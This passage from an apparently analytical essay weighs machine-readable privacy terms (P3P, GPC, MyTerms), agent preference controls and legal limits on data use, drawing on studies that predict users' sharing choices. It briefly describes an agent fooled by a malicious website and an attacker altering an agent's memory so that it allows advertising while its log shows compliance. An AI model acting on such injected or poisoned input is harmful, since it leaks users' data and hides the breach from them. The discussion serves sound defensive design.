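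Cranor reports that critics found P3P's vocabulary both too complicated and too crude, a problem that better enforcement would not have solved. Companies wanted separate terms for sharing data with parent companies, partners, subsidiaries and so on. At one point the working group had about three dozen proposed kinds of recipient, but it settled on six. When Cranor later built software for ordinary users, only three were worth showing them. Website owners also misread the vocabulary. For example, some commercial sites declared a "historical" purpose that the designers had meant for government record-keeping. In any scheme of fixed terms, a list detailed enough to describe companies' practices accurately is too detailed for most people to choose from.

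The working group closed in 2006 because too few companies were taking part, and W3C's *P3P Specification Working Group* page now lists both P3P and APPEL as retired.

Do Not Track was much simpler than P3P. The browser sent each website a signal that the user did not want to be tracked, and the website decided how to respond. Kochar and colleagues attribute the failure of both systems to a lack of enforcement, since Do Not Track relied on companies to regulate themselves. Do Not Track was weaker in one way, because it only sent a request, while Internet Explorer could block a cookie based on its P3P policy.

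### Global Privacy Control

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is also a preference signal. Browsers use it to instruct websites not to sell or share the visitor's data. Kochar and colleagues explain that the browser adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to the header of every request, and that programs running on the page can read the same choice from `navigator.globalPrivacyControl`. A website can also publish a small file at a standard address to announce that it honours the signal. Unlike Do Not Track, GPC has legal backing in California and some other states.

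The user turns GPC on once and never has to write a rule, so they can't make Jack's mistakes. But the signal carries only one message, which is the same for all data and every recipient. In the weekend booking, it would mean that the service should not sell the traveller's record to advertisers. It would not stop the service from using the phone number for its own marketing or keeping it for ten years, and it doesn't address whether the agent should send the passport number.

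### MyTerms

A newer standard lets people say more by offering the company a contract. IEEE (2026), the engineering body responsible for the Wi-Fi standard, published IEEE 7012-2025 on January 20, 2026, eight years after approving the project. This Standard for Machine Readable Privacy Terms, usually called MyTerms, covers agreements between individuals and websites, apps or AI agents.

On most of the web, the company offers the terms and the visitor can accept them or leave. Under MyTerms the individual makes the offer, in four steps:

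1. The person, or software acting for them, points to one or more standard agreements on a public roster. An independent, non-business organisation keeps the roster, much as Creative Commons keeps a set of copyright licences.
2. The service accepts one of these agreements or declines.
3. If it accepts, both sides sign electronically.
4. Both keep a matching record, which they can later retrieve, audit or use in a dispute.

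The standard does not include bargaining over the wording. This keeps the number of possible agreements small enough for software to match them and avoids the strategic behaviour that worried Cranor. If a service declines the terms, the person can keep a record of that too, according to Marks's notes in *MyTerms Launch* on a talk by Doc Searls, who chairs the working group.

A contract requires both parties to agree, whereas a privacy policy is one-sided. This argument for using a contract goes back to the original project request, which Customer Commons' *P7012* page reproduces. One of the agreements would suit the traveller fairly well. TechSpot reports that it allows a site to show people advertisements as long as the site does not track them.

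MyTerms could also help people choose between companies. In InfoQ's (2026) example, a shopper sets privacy terms along with a maximum price and a latest delivery date, then sees only shops that have accepted the terms. P3P's supporters had hoped for a similar market in privacy. For the traveller, this would be more useful than learning at the checkout that the cheapest booking service wants to sell the record.

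IEEE leaves the technical details open. *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (Curtis, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes one way to fill them in. It gives an example list of five agreements, starting with the strictest, which lets a company use data only to deliver the service. The next four add, one at a time, analytics, tracking, profiling, and sharing with third parties. The website lists the agreements it requires or supports, and the person's software looks for one the person has already approved.

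Under the draft, if the traveller has approved only the strictest agreement and the booking service insists on analytics, the software must tell the traveller to sign the looser agreement to continue. The traveller must still accept or leave, but has to understand only five standard agreements instead of a new privacy policy each time. In one of the draft's examples, a person who has approved the two strictest agreements gets the looser of the two if the website supports it.

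Curtis offers three levels of proof that someone signed. The lowest is a tick box. At the highest, an outside auditor can confirm, without reading the signed agreement, that nobody has altered it. But at every level the traveller has to trust the company to do what it agreed to. IEEE's *Individual Defined Privacy Terms Roadmap* says people have no easy way to audit whether companies comply with their privacy policies. Matching records solve part of this problem by showing what the company promised, but the traveller still has to find out whether the company kept its promise.

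There is little sign so far that companies are adopting MyTerms. The website Agent Community says the project is at an early stage and mentions broken links on its site. InfoQ quotes an executive at Yoti, an age-verification company, who thinks MyTerms could help companies handle children's data properly, but this endorsement doesn't show that companies are signing agreements with customers. Companies have a reason to hesitate, because by signing a contract they give up freedoms that they keep under a privacy policy.

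### Preferences for AI agents

GPC and the sample agreements for MyTerms mostly concern what a company does with data. An AI agent raises further questions, such as whether it may run in the background or buy something without asking. Kochar and colleagues listed the preferences people should be able to express about agents. They started with privacy laws and earlier research, then revised the list after auditing the controls that AI products already offer.

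Kochar and colleagues sort a user's preferences into five categories, which cover the time from an agent's arrival on the user's computer to its departure. The default is strict data minimisation, so advertising and AI training are off unless the user allows them.

| Category | What the person decides | Some results of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Whether their software may include an AI agent, and whether it may run in the background | 18 of 22 products let users turn an AI feature off |
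| Collection | What the agent may record, including what they type, how they behave while typing, and its own actions | 19 of 30 let users stop the product from keeping what they submit |
| Secondary use | Whether their data may go to advertisers, AI training, other companies or human reviewers | 18 of 29 offer an opt-out from training, and 6 of 30 from human review |
| Persistence | Whether the agent may stay after the task, start new work or spread to other apps | 14 of 25 let users pause or delete scheduled tasks |
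| Autonomy | Which decisions the agent may make alone | 19 of 28 let users require approval before the agent acts |

The totals differ because some controls make no sense for some products, such as an option to turn off the AI in a chatbot.

For the audit, Kochar and colleagues selected the ten largest technology companies, the ten most valuable AI companies, and two other chatbot makers, xAI and DeepSeek. Four of the 22 had no suitable product, which left 30 products from 18 companies. In October 2026 the researchers used Claude Opus 5.5 to search the companies' policies and help pages, then checked every page themselves. They found 788 settings and actions that limited what a product did. Of these, 567 (72%) fitted the five categories and 21 concerned only how long a company keeps data. The other 200 had functions such as deleting or exporting old data.

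Opt-outs were least common for some of the ways companies use data after a task. Only 14 of the 29 products let people opt out of having their data sold or shared for advertising, and only 7 let them opt out of its use for analytics or product improvement. The traveller would find these uses the hardest to notice.

Some of the controls also do less than their names suggest. Claude keeps "incognito" chats for 30 days, Gemini keeps "temporary" chats for 72 hours, and Perplexity keeps incognito threads for 24 hours. Kochar and colleagues propose that products discard a conversation by default once the task no longer needs it. Companies documented the default for only 40% of the settings. The researchers read documentation and did not test the products, so they cannot say whether the controls work.

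The category of autonomy includes a rule that an agent may not express preferences on its user's behalf, which directly contradicts the case for a trusted agent. Kochar and colleagues would let people sort tasks into tiers, for example by how sensitive the data is or whether they can undo the result, and let the agent act freely in some of them. The agent could then choose between two flights if the traveller had allowed it to, but it could not tell the booking service that the traveller accepts advertising just because most similar people do. The rule would prohibit most of what makes Valexander different from a list of settings. It would also stop Freiberger's agent from accepting cookies based on a user's profile, and Zhang and colleagues' proposed agent from inferring permissions from past reactions.

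The rule is hard to follow. Kochar and colleagues hold that people who ask for a task implicitly agree to whatever data use it requires, but the agent will often be the one deciding what that is. If it wrongly concludes that a hotel booking requires a date of birth, it has in effect expressed a preference on its user's behalf. Kochar and colleagues recognise that working out what data a request in ordinary language requires is an unsolved problem. Fixed terms therefore reduce the agent's use of judgement but don't eliminate it.

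### What the prototypes showed

Kochar and colleagues built eight small working systems to test whether software could carry such preferences from one agent to another and act on them. In the first, a user asks for help planning a trip to Japan. The preference is attached to every message between the agents and tools, and the last of these refuses to save the trip to the user's profile or read the user's history. The user gets the same itinerary as before.

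Three other prototypes also gave users the same result whether their preferences were on or off. In the first, a patient who asked about a blood pressure reading could separately switch off analytics, AI training and drug advertising. In the second, a person who ran eight searches on subjects such as food benefits and anxiety could stop the search tool from saving its inferences about their health and finances, though it still made them. The third, a writing assistant, polished an email about a pay rise without keeping the sentence its user had deleted or a record of their 42-second pause over the salary.

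In another prototype, an update added an email tool and a behaviour tracker to an office assistant six months after the user signed up. Both stayed off until the user approved them. In the booking prototype, the platform's default settings let the agent take four of six actions without approval. Under the user's own preferences, it had to ask before doing anything they had not specifically allowed.

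In the prototype about memory, users who protect their privacy by having each session discarded have to repeat themselves. If a user tells the assistant in one session that they are vegetarian and on a tight budget, then asks about restaurants in the next, the assistant no longer has either fact.

The most worrying result came from a prototype in which a user asks an agent to research the iPhone 17 across eight technology publishers. The agent sent the user's preference with each query, and the publishers that honoured it stopped logging. But the queries also passed through the language model provider's systems, and the provider's log of which publishers the agent contacted, in what order and with what questions, was "basically unchanged". The provider could see the whole search, not just the part visible to each publisher. Kochar and colleagues add that recording whether someone has opted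 out creates more data about them, and that if any company in the chain drops the signal, those further along can't follow it.

The researchers wrote both the software that sent the preferences and the software that received them, so the prototypes show that obeying is technically possible but not that companies will do it. Checking is also much easier when the agent runs on the user's own computer, where the user can see whether it has deleted its files. If the agent runs in the cloud and completes a purchase overnight, the user has to take the company's word for it.

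For purchases and sensitive disclosures, Kochar and colleagues recommend a check outside the language model. A separate program would compare the agent's final request with a record of what the user approved and let it through only if the two matched. The model could then not send the traveller's passport number on its own, even if it had misunderstood the traveller or been fooled by a malicious website. The case for fixed terms is strongest here because the software holds the data and can enforce the rule without anyone else's cooperation.

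### Requests that the terms do not cover

The main objection to fixed terms is that they are too coarse, because nobody can write rules for requests they have not foreseen. The traveller's rules don't mention children's names, and "use data only to deliver the service" does not settle whether the hotel may ring to offer an earlier check-in. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that what people want depends on the task. Longer lists of terms don't help much, as P3P's three dozen kinds of recipient showed.

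Supporters reply that software should refuse anything the terms do not cover, or ask the person about it, as the booking prototype does. This is a good reply for disclosure, because a traveller who refuses to give the children's names can still provide them later, but cannot take them back once the service has them. Under this rule, people with coarse terms mostly lose time and occasionally miss a cheap fare.

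The agent's questions could still take up a lot of a person's time. Kochar and colleagues warn that too many controls could bring back the flood of cookie banners, and they want user studies before anyone standardises their controls. Asking is a minor nuisance if one request in fifty falls outside a person's terms, but privacy fatigue will set in if one in three does. Kochar and colleagues did not measure how often requests fall outside a person's terms.

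One way to ask people fewer questions is to let them choose how much detail to share instead of judging each item. Maeda and colleagues took this approach with Puda, which they developed in a project led by the Japanese technology company SoftBank. Puda records a person's browsing and prepares three versions of the record, and the user decides which one an outside agent receives. The most revealing version lists the pages they visited, with summaries. The second contains only keywords, which might still include the name of an illness or a town. The third contains only interests from a fixed list of categories, 810 of them at the most detailed setting. A language model picks the categories, but it can't add a name or an address that isn't on the list.

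Maeda and colleagues tested Puda with a travel-planning agent. Eight people browsed the web as 20 fictional characters, and the agent's language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also scored the resulting plans out of five. Plans based on the full browsing history averaged 4.32, and those based on the detailed categories averaged 4.20, or 97.2% as much. This percentage understates the loss, because plans based only on a basic profile already scored 3.30. The categories kept about 88% of the improvement that the full history gave over the basic profile. The scores are rough, since the model's ratings agreed only moderately with human judges' ratings.

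Still, the result suggests that an agent can often do its job with much less data than people now give it, and that a simple choice between three levels may be enough for tasks like this one. The characters would not have been anonymous, because the travel planner received the basic profile, which included a name, address and date of birth, along with the categories. Maeda and colleagues sent the browsing data to a cloud model to choose the categories, as a stand-in for a future model on the user's device. They designed but did not build the part that checks what the user has authorised. Puda controls only what data the travel planner receives, not how the planner uses it afterwards.

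## The case for limiting data uses by law instead

A trusted agent and a set of fixed terms both leave the decision to the traveller or to something acting for them. Many privacy scholars think the law already gives that decision too much weight. If agreement makes almost any data use legitimate, then software that agrees faster and more accurately does not fix the problem, and the law should limit the uses themselves. Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning notice and consent "in droves", and backs a plan by Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, and two colleagues to move beyond it.

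### Harms from combined data

In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, Solove (2013) uses "privacy self-management" to mean a system in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh each use. He thinks this would fail even if people read every notice and reasoned well, because many harms come from pieces of data that different companies gather over years and then combine.

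The article, which also appeared in Spanish as *La autogestión de la privacidad y el dilema del consentimiento*, illustrates this with numbered facts. A person reveals fact 1 and later fact 2, both harmless. Someone combines them and learns fact 3, which the person never revealed and did not expect anyone to find out. The same can happen to someone who gives away 50,000 pieces of data over ten years without harm. The 50,001st looks just as innocent, but a newly invented algorithm combines it with the earlier ones to deduce a 50,002nd, which harms the person even though none of their choices was foolish given what they knew.

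The traveller's weekend away might be in a town with a well-known fertility clinic. The hotel booking, a pharmacy loyalty card and a gap in a work calendar each reveal little alone, but a company that had all three could reasonably guess that the traveller was seeking fertility treatment.

An agent's one advantage here is that it can keep a record of every disclosure it has made and compare each new request with the whole list. If the pharmacy's app asked for the traveller's calendar, the agent might identify what the app could infer from it.

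But the agent's list covers only what went through the agent. It leaves out purchases at a till and whatever the pharmacy bought from a data broker, and it can't account for algorithms that don't exist yet. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) writes that after more than 25 years of studying privacy, he still lacks the information to decide confidently whether to use a smart doorbell. Judging one company properly would mean questioning its privacy officer and engineers, reading its contracts with other firms, and seeing a map of where the data goes. An agent could process this information in minutes, but companies don't publish it.

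An agent could refuse to share any data that might later be combined with other data in a way the person would object to. Almost any data might be, so the agent would end up refusing everything the task did not need. Supporters of legal limits want much the same rule for everyone, including people who have no agent. The law can also prohibit a company from using a fact after the company has deduced it, whereas an agent has to decide earlier, when a service asks for the data.

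### Data about other people

Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argues that the most powerful technology companies collect data mainly to learn about groups. The companies find out what people who share certain features tend to do, then apply the finding to everyone with those features, including people who never gave them data. Viljoen calls the relation between a person and the company "vertical" and the relations among people with shared features "horizontal". Privacy law deals with the vertical relation but barely addresses the horizontal ones.

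Suppose the traveller's agent lets the booking service analyse the booking. The service learns from thousands of such bookings that people who need a room near a hospital at short notice rarely compare prices, so it charges the next such customer more. That customer's agent never received a request it could refuse. Refusing wouldn't help the traveller much either, because if enough similar customers allow the analysis, the service can apply what it learned from them as soon as the traveller searches for a room.

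A better agent would not solve this problem, just as it would not protect the relatives in King's example of the genetic database. In *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, Bougiakiotis (2026) rejects the assumption that society would get the best level of privacy if ordinary people could decide as well as an ideal decision-maker. The case for a trusted agent rests almost entirely on that assumption.

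Individual preferences can also block uses that would do good. A city might need records of thousands of journeys to plan its night buses, but each passenger has little reason to agree to share theirs. Viljoen therefore wants democratic institutions to govern data, both to stop harmful uses and to permit useful ones.

The data trusts and cooperatives that the World Economic Forum task force described only partly meet this objection. Because one body decides for many people, they help when the members are also the people affected. But people join them voluntarily, and a company can apply a pattern it learns from outsiders to members just as well. Members will also disagree, and Freiberger asks whose tolerance for risk should prevail when preferences within a cooperative conflict.

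Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose "collective consent assemblies", which draw on citizens' assemblies, for cases where asking each person is not feasible. An assembly could take outsiders' interests into account, but it would need legal authority to bind people who never joined. Collective intermediaries seem to answer Viljoen better the more they resemble a legislature rather than a personal agent.

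### When agreeing costs nothing

The US Video Privacy Protection Act used to require a customer's consent each time a company disclosed a video they had watched. As Solove recounts, Netflix wanted to make it easier for customers to share their viewing on social media, so it lobbied Congress, which changed the law to let one consent cover everything a person watches for two years. The legal scholar William McGeveran objected that people would disclose videos they would have kept private if the company had asked about each one. Pre-consent through an agent would extend the same arrangement to every service.

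In a related economic argument, Frischmann and Vardi (2025) say in *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design* that companies make too many digital contracts and put too much in them because the contracts cost so little. An agent could make this worse. A form with forty questions drives customers away, but an agent can answer forty questions as easily as one, so companies have less reason to keep the form short.

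An agent that refuses by default would have the opposite effect, because it makes refusing as easy as agreeing. The service would get nearly forty refusals to its forty questions. But the World Economic Forum task force expected people with agents to share more. A single yes may also have wider effects. *Contextual Consent* (2026), which includes a randomised field experiment on a large online platform, found that consent decisions on one screen affect decisions elsewhere on the platform. An agent that learns from past answers could turn such an effect into a lasting rule.

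The rules on what companies may do with people's data without their consent therefore matter a lot. Kochar and colleagues want the law to require data minimisation by default, with exceptions only when people demonstrably understand what they are agreeing to.

Many privacy laws already require data minimisation, but they usually measure it against a purpose that the company defines. If a booking service says its purpose is to improve its services, every click on its site is arguably necessary, so the rule excludes nothing. Under the task-based rule that Kochar and colleagues prefer, the service would have to show that it could not arrange the trip without the data, and rewording its policy would not change that requirement.

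| Data use | Purpose the service could state | Needed for that purpose? | Needed for the trip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number, for news of a cancelled flight | Managing bookings | Yes | Yes |
| Phone number, for car-hire offers | Offering related services | Yes | No |
| Passport number | Checking identity | Yes | Only if the airline or the border requires it |
| Clicks and searches on the site | Improving services | Yes | No |
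| Booking record, for advertisers | Funding the service through advertising | Yes | No |

The task-based rule would protect travellers who have never thought about advertising as well as those who have written a rule against it. But this traveller also wanted to be asked before the agent sent a passport number, and a law that permits any data use the trip requires would let the agent send it without asking.

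Someone also has to work out what data the trip requires. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that European rules expect organisations to identify privacy risks before they deploy a system, but that it is difficult to specify in advance what data an agent will process or why. An agent may discover halfway through a booking that the airline requires a visa number. So the legal approach needs judgement as well, and regulators and courts exercise some of it only after the data has been shared.

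### Proof that the person understood

For the exceptions, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, propose a standard called demonstrably informed consent. A company seeking consent would have to produce reliable evidence that the person understood the important terms, and a ticked box would not be enough. Frischmann and Rajtmajer note that companies already collect this kind of evidence in online training courses, which make people pause and answer questions before continuing.

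Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, tested how well 293 parents of children aged three to eight understood a learning website's privacy policy. The parents, who had to decide whether a child could use the site, read the policy in one of six formats and then took a six-question quiz. They needed five correct answers to pass. In the most successful format, which followed the plain text with a timed slideshow, 41.7% passed at the first attempt. Three of the formats let parents consent whatever their score, and 97.3% of those who failed consented.

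The 97.3% is less worrying than it sounds. Before deciding, those parents saw the correct answers to the questions they had got wrong, so some may have understood the terms by then. They were also paid participants looking at a website the researchers had built, and had less reason to worry than they would at home. The pass rates are more troubling, because most parents failed the first time even with slides and enforced pauses. Of those who completed a second attempt, 64.9% improved their score.

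Nobody could take such a test for every website. At five minutes each, the 1,462 sites in McDonald and Cranor's estimate would take about 122 hours a year. The proposal is practical only if data minimisation gets rid of nearly all the requests first.

An agent could not give this kind of consent for its user, because Frischmann and Rajtmajer's standard depends on what the user intends and understands. It could explain the terms before the test, which might be one of its better uses. But an agent that fills in forms could probably also take the test, and the company would then have evidence that the user understood the terms even if the user did not.

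### An agent with access to everything

An agent that checks every request in context has to know a great deal about its user. Xu and Li (2026), in *From Fragmentation to Integration*, showed 116 people in the United States storyboards of nine imagined privacy agents. The three favourites all managed data that people had already shared. One would periodically ask its user whether their preferences had changed, monitor what they shared, and adjust the data that apps already held. It would need access to all those apps, so anyone who broke into the agent could reach them too.

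Data protection authorities have started to warn about this kind of access. In February 2026 the Spanish authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages of guidance on agents. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the AEPD advises organisations to separate what an agent remembers about different users and activities, strictly limit how long it keeps the data, and make sure they can erase it. The Dutch authority warned the same month that highly autonomous agents with broad access to systems pose serious security and data protection risks, for which the organisation deploying them remains fully accountable.

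*Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by autumn the AEPD had received its first notification of a breach carried out by an agent, which changed personal data and accessed invoices. One notification doesn't show how common such breaches are, but it does show that agents can alter data as well as leak it. In October the AEPD advised people not to give agents permanent authorisations and to review the agents' memory and history, according to *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (Europa Press, 2026).

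Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises several global technology companies on behalf of the whole EU. On December 4, it said in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) that it had spent recent weeks talking with some of these companies about agents and the training of related AI models.

Memory is hard to restrict because it is much of what makes an agent useful. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that as an agent's memory grows, the data in it becomes less closely tied to its original purpose and harder to delete. An attacker who can alter the memory can distort what the agent does later. For a preference check, this could be worse than a leak. If someone changed the traveller's "never for advertising" to "allow", the agent would permit advertising uses from then on, and its log would record that it had followed the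 rule.

How much this counts against preference checks depends on the design. An agent that already reads its user's mail and calendar creates most of the exposure whether or not it checks preferences, and the check adds a profile of those preferences. Somebody who installed such an agent only to protect their privacy would take on the whole risk for that one benefit. Global Privacy Control, by contrast, needs no access to anyone's mail. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* mentions two ways to reduce the exposure: processing sensitive data on the user's own device, and filtering what reaches the agent's reasoning. A separate checking program like the one Kochar and colleagues recommend would also help, because for simple checks it needs only the traveller's rules and the request.

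The AEPD's advice on permanent authorisations is harder to reconcile with a trusted agent, which appeals to people mainly because it can act while they are asleep. Still, the AEPD does not want people to avoid agents altogether. PPC Land's *Spain's data watchdog maps the hidden GDPR risks of agentic AI* quotes the AEPD's warning that both "irrational rejection" and "uncritical acceptance" can be harmful.

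### Lawful uses on which people differ

Suppose the law stopped the booking service from selling the traveller's record and made it delete the phone number after the trip. The hotel might still offer to remember a nut allergy for the next visit, and the airline might offer a discount in return for permission to study the traveller's journeys. Some travellers would gladly accept both offers, and others would refuse both. Supporters of agents and of fixed terms reply that somebody has to make these decisions, and that a quiz about a nut allergy would be absurd.

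Solove accepts much of this reply. Some people want to trade their data for discounts or let an app track their location, and a government that settled every such case in advance would control people too closely and couldn't keep up with new uses. Solove would keep consent but make it weaker. "Murky consent" would give a company only a limited licence to use data, which regulators could declare invalid. The company would have to obtain consent appropriately, avoid thwarting people's reasonable expectations, act loyally towards them and avoid unreasonable risks. If the traveller's agent mistakenly agreed to advertising, the booking service could not treat that as permission to use the record however it liked.

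Frischmann and Rajtmajer object to tolerating consent that isn't real, and Bougiakiotis would abolish it. But the reply that legal limits cannot replace preferences entirely seems right. It is much less persuasive as an argument against having limits, because limits also make delegation safer. An agent's mistakes matter less when the law already forbids the worst things a company could do with the data. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025) recommends a similar combination of protecting and empowering people in *Informed Consent*, an article about online advertising that tracks people's behaviour.

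Supporters of all three positions accept that clicking "agree" is poor evidence of what somebody wants, that nobody has time to judge every request personally, and that companies won't restrain themselves without legal pressure. All but those who would abolish consent would let individuals decide about at least some lawful uses, so even under strict laws an agent or a list of terms would need to reflect what the person wants.

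## Do people have preferences that an agent can check against?

A preference check needs a record of what the person wants, and an agent could use three kinds. A rule is a general statement by the person, such as the traveller's "never for advertising". A precedent is the person's decision about an earlier request, such as giving a phone number to another hotel last spring. A prediction is an estimate based on what similar people chose. Only rules and precedents are stated preferences, though the World Economic Forum's Valexander would use predictions too.

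All three are useful only if people want roughly the same thing from one request to the next.

### What people say and what they do

Researchers have doubted for decades that people have preferences an agent can check against. People who say they worry about privacy often give their data away for a small benefit, a gap known as the privacy paradox. If this gap held everywhere, the rules a person states would poorly predict what that person would choose.

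Part of the gap may be resignation. Some people want control over their data but stop trying because they don't believe they can get it. Another part comes from asking about privacy in general. *Taste for Privacy* (Lovato, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 782 students at the University of Vermont about sharing identifying data with 17 kinds of recipient. The students were most comfortable with friends, doctors and relatives, and least comfortable with strangers and companies they had never bought from. Each extra point of discomfort with social media platforms, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 37% higher odds of more private account settings, though both the discomfort and the settings were self-reported. An agent can therefore learn much more from a preference like "ask me before giving data to a company I've never used" than from "I'm a private person".

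An older approach sorts people into types. Alan Westin's surveys divided the public into privacy fundamentalists, pragmatists and the unconcerned, and Freiberger's proposed agent still uses some of these labels. At Carnegie Mellon, Jialiu Lin and colleagues grouped phone users by their preferences about app permissions and found four patterns, as Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) recount in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*. Some of the same researchers later built an assistant that recommended permission settings to phone users. Phones made this fairly easy because apps ask for the same few things, such as location, contacts and the camera, whereas an agent may be asked for things as different as a visa number and a child's shoe size.

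### How 205 people answered an agent's requests

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied this wider range of requests. The researchers recruited 205 adults in the United States and dropped two for invalid answers. Participants spent about 18 minutes on a website, training an imaginary personal assistant. The researchers had prepared 65 tasks in eight areas of life, including travel, finance and health, and listed the data each task needed.

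Participants first picked the tools and data they thought some of the tasks required. They then answered 20 questions about what the assistant could share, choosing from "always", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" and "never". Five of the 20 questions included data the task didn't need. The website warned people that the assistant might ask for too much, and it began with questions about privacy to make them wary.

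Participants still gave away too much data. Only 3% never approved unnecessary data, and 90% of all participants approved it for at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. They withheld necessary data less often, but only 8.9% never did so, and no participant gave the appropriate answer every time.

"Appropriate" here means matching the researchers' list. Someone who would rather miss a flight than share a passport number is therefore counted as making a mistake, though the refusal may be what they want. Participants withheld passport information 54% of the time and a child's name 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues think many of these refusals were deliberate.

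The over-sharing is harder to dismiss. Even when participants had just correctly judged that a task didn't need some piece of data, they let the assistant share it more than a third of the time. When they wrongly thought the task needed it, they let the assistant share it about 78% of the time. Some of the over-shared data was harmless, like the name of an online workspace.

Wu and colleagues conclude that preferences are mostly consistent within a context, but the degree of consistency varies widely. For entertainment and smart-home devices, about 85% of participants either allowed everything or refused everything. For shopping, finance and travel, between 32% and 44% did. Answers were least uniform in the contexts where mistakes are most serious. Uniform answers are also weak evidence of a preference, since someone who clicked "yes" throughout without reading would count as perfectly consistent.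 All the answers also came from one sitting.

Participants also tended to agree with each other. Among pairs who saw the same requests, 69.7% gave similar answers for at least 60% of the data types. Some of this agreement is due to chance, because two people who each approved 80% of requests at random would agree on about two-thirds of them. Participants largely agreed about sharing their hobbies and music history. They split almost evenly over account credentials and employment details, and nearly as evenly over passports and travel itineraries.

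### How well a model predicts the answers

Wu and colleagues used these answers to build a predictor with two parts. In one, a language model predicts a person's next decision from their past decisions, age, education, and attitudes to AI and privacy. The other uses collaborative filtering, the technique online shops use to recommend products, to find people with similar records and fill in the missing answers. The language model receives the high-confidence results of this filtering before it makes its prediction.

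The full system was right 85.1% of the time. With no past decisions to learn from, it was right 66.9% of the time, and decisions on one to four past tasks raised this by 10.8 percentage points. When it answered only the requests it was most confident about, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but it left the other 74.1% of requests for the person to decide.

For a brand-new user, the predictor was no more accurate, at 66.9%, than an agent that approved every request. Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 5,244 were approvals, so such an agent would have been right 69.3% of the time. But it would also have shared all the data people wanted to withhold, whereas the predictor wrongly approved about 31% of the requests for that data.

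Suppose someone's agent meets 40 requests a week, and the predictor does as well on them as it did in the test:

| What the predictor has to go on | Requests it decides | Wrong decisions | Requests left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| No past decisions | 40 | 13 | 0 |
| Decisions on one to four past tasks | 40 | 9 | 0 |
| Full history | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Full history, confident cases only | 10 | About one every two weeks | 30 |

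With a full history, about two of the six weekly mistakes, or roughly 100 a year, would be disclosures the person would have refused. The other four would be refusals of disclosures they would have allowed. The cautious version makes far fewer mistakes but asks the person more than four questions a day, which is a lot for a system meant to prevent privacy fatigue.

Even these figures are optimistic, because Wu and colleagues tested the predictor only on "always" and "never" answers. More than half of the answers in the study were one of the two options ending in "ask me next time". With the same mix, a person with 40 requests a week would want to be asked about 22 of them, and the researchers did not test whether the predictor could identify those requests. Participants who named travel as a privacy concern gave fewer "always" and fewer "never" answers about travel than others did. They mostly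 wanted to be asked, a preference that a system limited to yes or no cannot represent.

The predictor's accuracy also varied widely between people. It was right 97.6% of the time for the fifth of users with the most accurate predictions and 69.7% for the fifth with the least accurate. It made no mistakes about hobbies but was right about payment details only 59.1% of the time. Most of its mistakes about payment details were refusals to share them when the person would have agreed, so an agent relying on it would fail to make a wanted booking more often than it would leak a card number.

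### Rules, precedents and predictions

The best evidence on rules comes from Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*. They collected 307 short privacy statements from smartphone users and 14,682 decisions about what 14 popular apps could access. The statements ranged from vague ("I am very concerned about my privacy") to precise ("I share location only for the purpose of navigation"). A language model given no information about the user matched the majority's choice in up to 86% of the tasks, but matched some individuals' choices as little as 27% of the time.

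Giving the model a person's statement generally improved agreement, in some cases to 100%, but lowered it for some people. The benefit seemed to depend on how good the statement was and whether the person's own decisions followed it. Very privacy-conscious people gained the most. This makes sense, because a model can predict what a typical person wants without being told. Rules are most valuable to people with unusual preferences, because predictions based on what other people want would serve them worst.

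In *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions*, Fawaz, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) compared how well people's earlier decisions and their general attitudes predict their privacy choices. One of their datasets was a survey of 1,737 people in the UK about what a smart-home assistant could share, with whom and why. A language model turned some of each person's answers into a short written profile, and a second model used the profile to predict other answers. Profiles based on earlier sharing decisions predicted later ones with 87% accuracy, compared with 67% for profiles based on attitudes. In a survey about sharing biometric data, the figures were 63% and 50%.

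So precedents worked better than broad statements of concern, though the study did not test precise rules like the traveller's. The 87% figure also overstates how well precedents would work in practice. The survey asked each person about 144 sharing questions, all built the same way, and the researchers discarded neutral answers. The model therefore had around a hundred precedents for each new question and only had to predict whether the person would find the sharing acceptable. An agent dealing with hotels, clinics and tax offices will seldom have so many close matches.

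Fawaz and colleagues also found that people who followed firm rules, such as never sharing their location, were easier to predict than people who seemed to contradict themselves. One person in the second group would let almost everyone at home see their ride-sharing destinations, but not their partner. Somebody planning to leave a violent partner would answer in just this way, yet a model might treat the answer as noise. Such an exception may matter more than everything else in the person's record, and a written rule is the safest way to protect it.

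Agents predict a person's choices poorly when they have none of that person's past decisions to work from. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) gave nine language models the backgrounds of 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The models had to predict each person's answers about sharing data with AI systems and chatbots. The best model was right 40.4% of the time. Most questions had four or five possible answers, so this is well above chance and can't be compared directly with the yes-or-no results. But on average, knowing a person's experience with AI and privacy attitudes made the models only 3.3 percentage points more accurate than knowing nothing about the person. Larger models and more reasoning hardly helped.

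Age, gender and education added almost nothing by themselves, and the Vermont survey suggests why. Students of colour were on average 0.65 points less comfortable than white students about sharing data with the police. But the typical spread between individual students was 1.2 to 1.7 points, depending on the recipient, so knowing someone's group does little to predict how comfortable that person is. This supports the earlier doubts about Valexander's use of age and gender.

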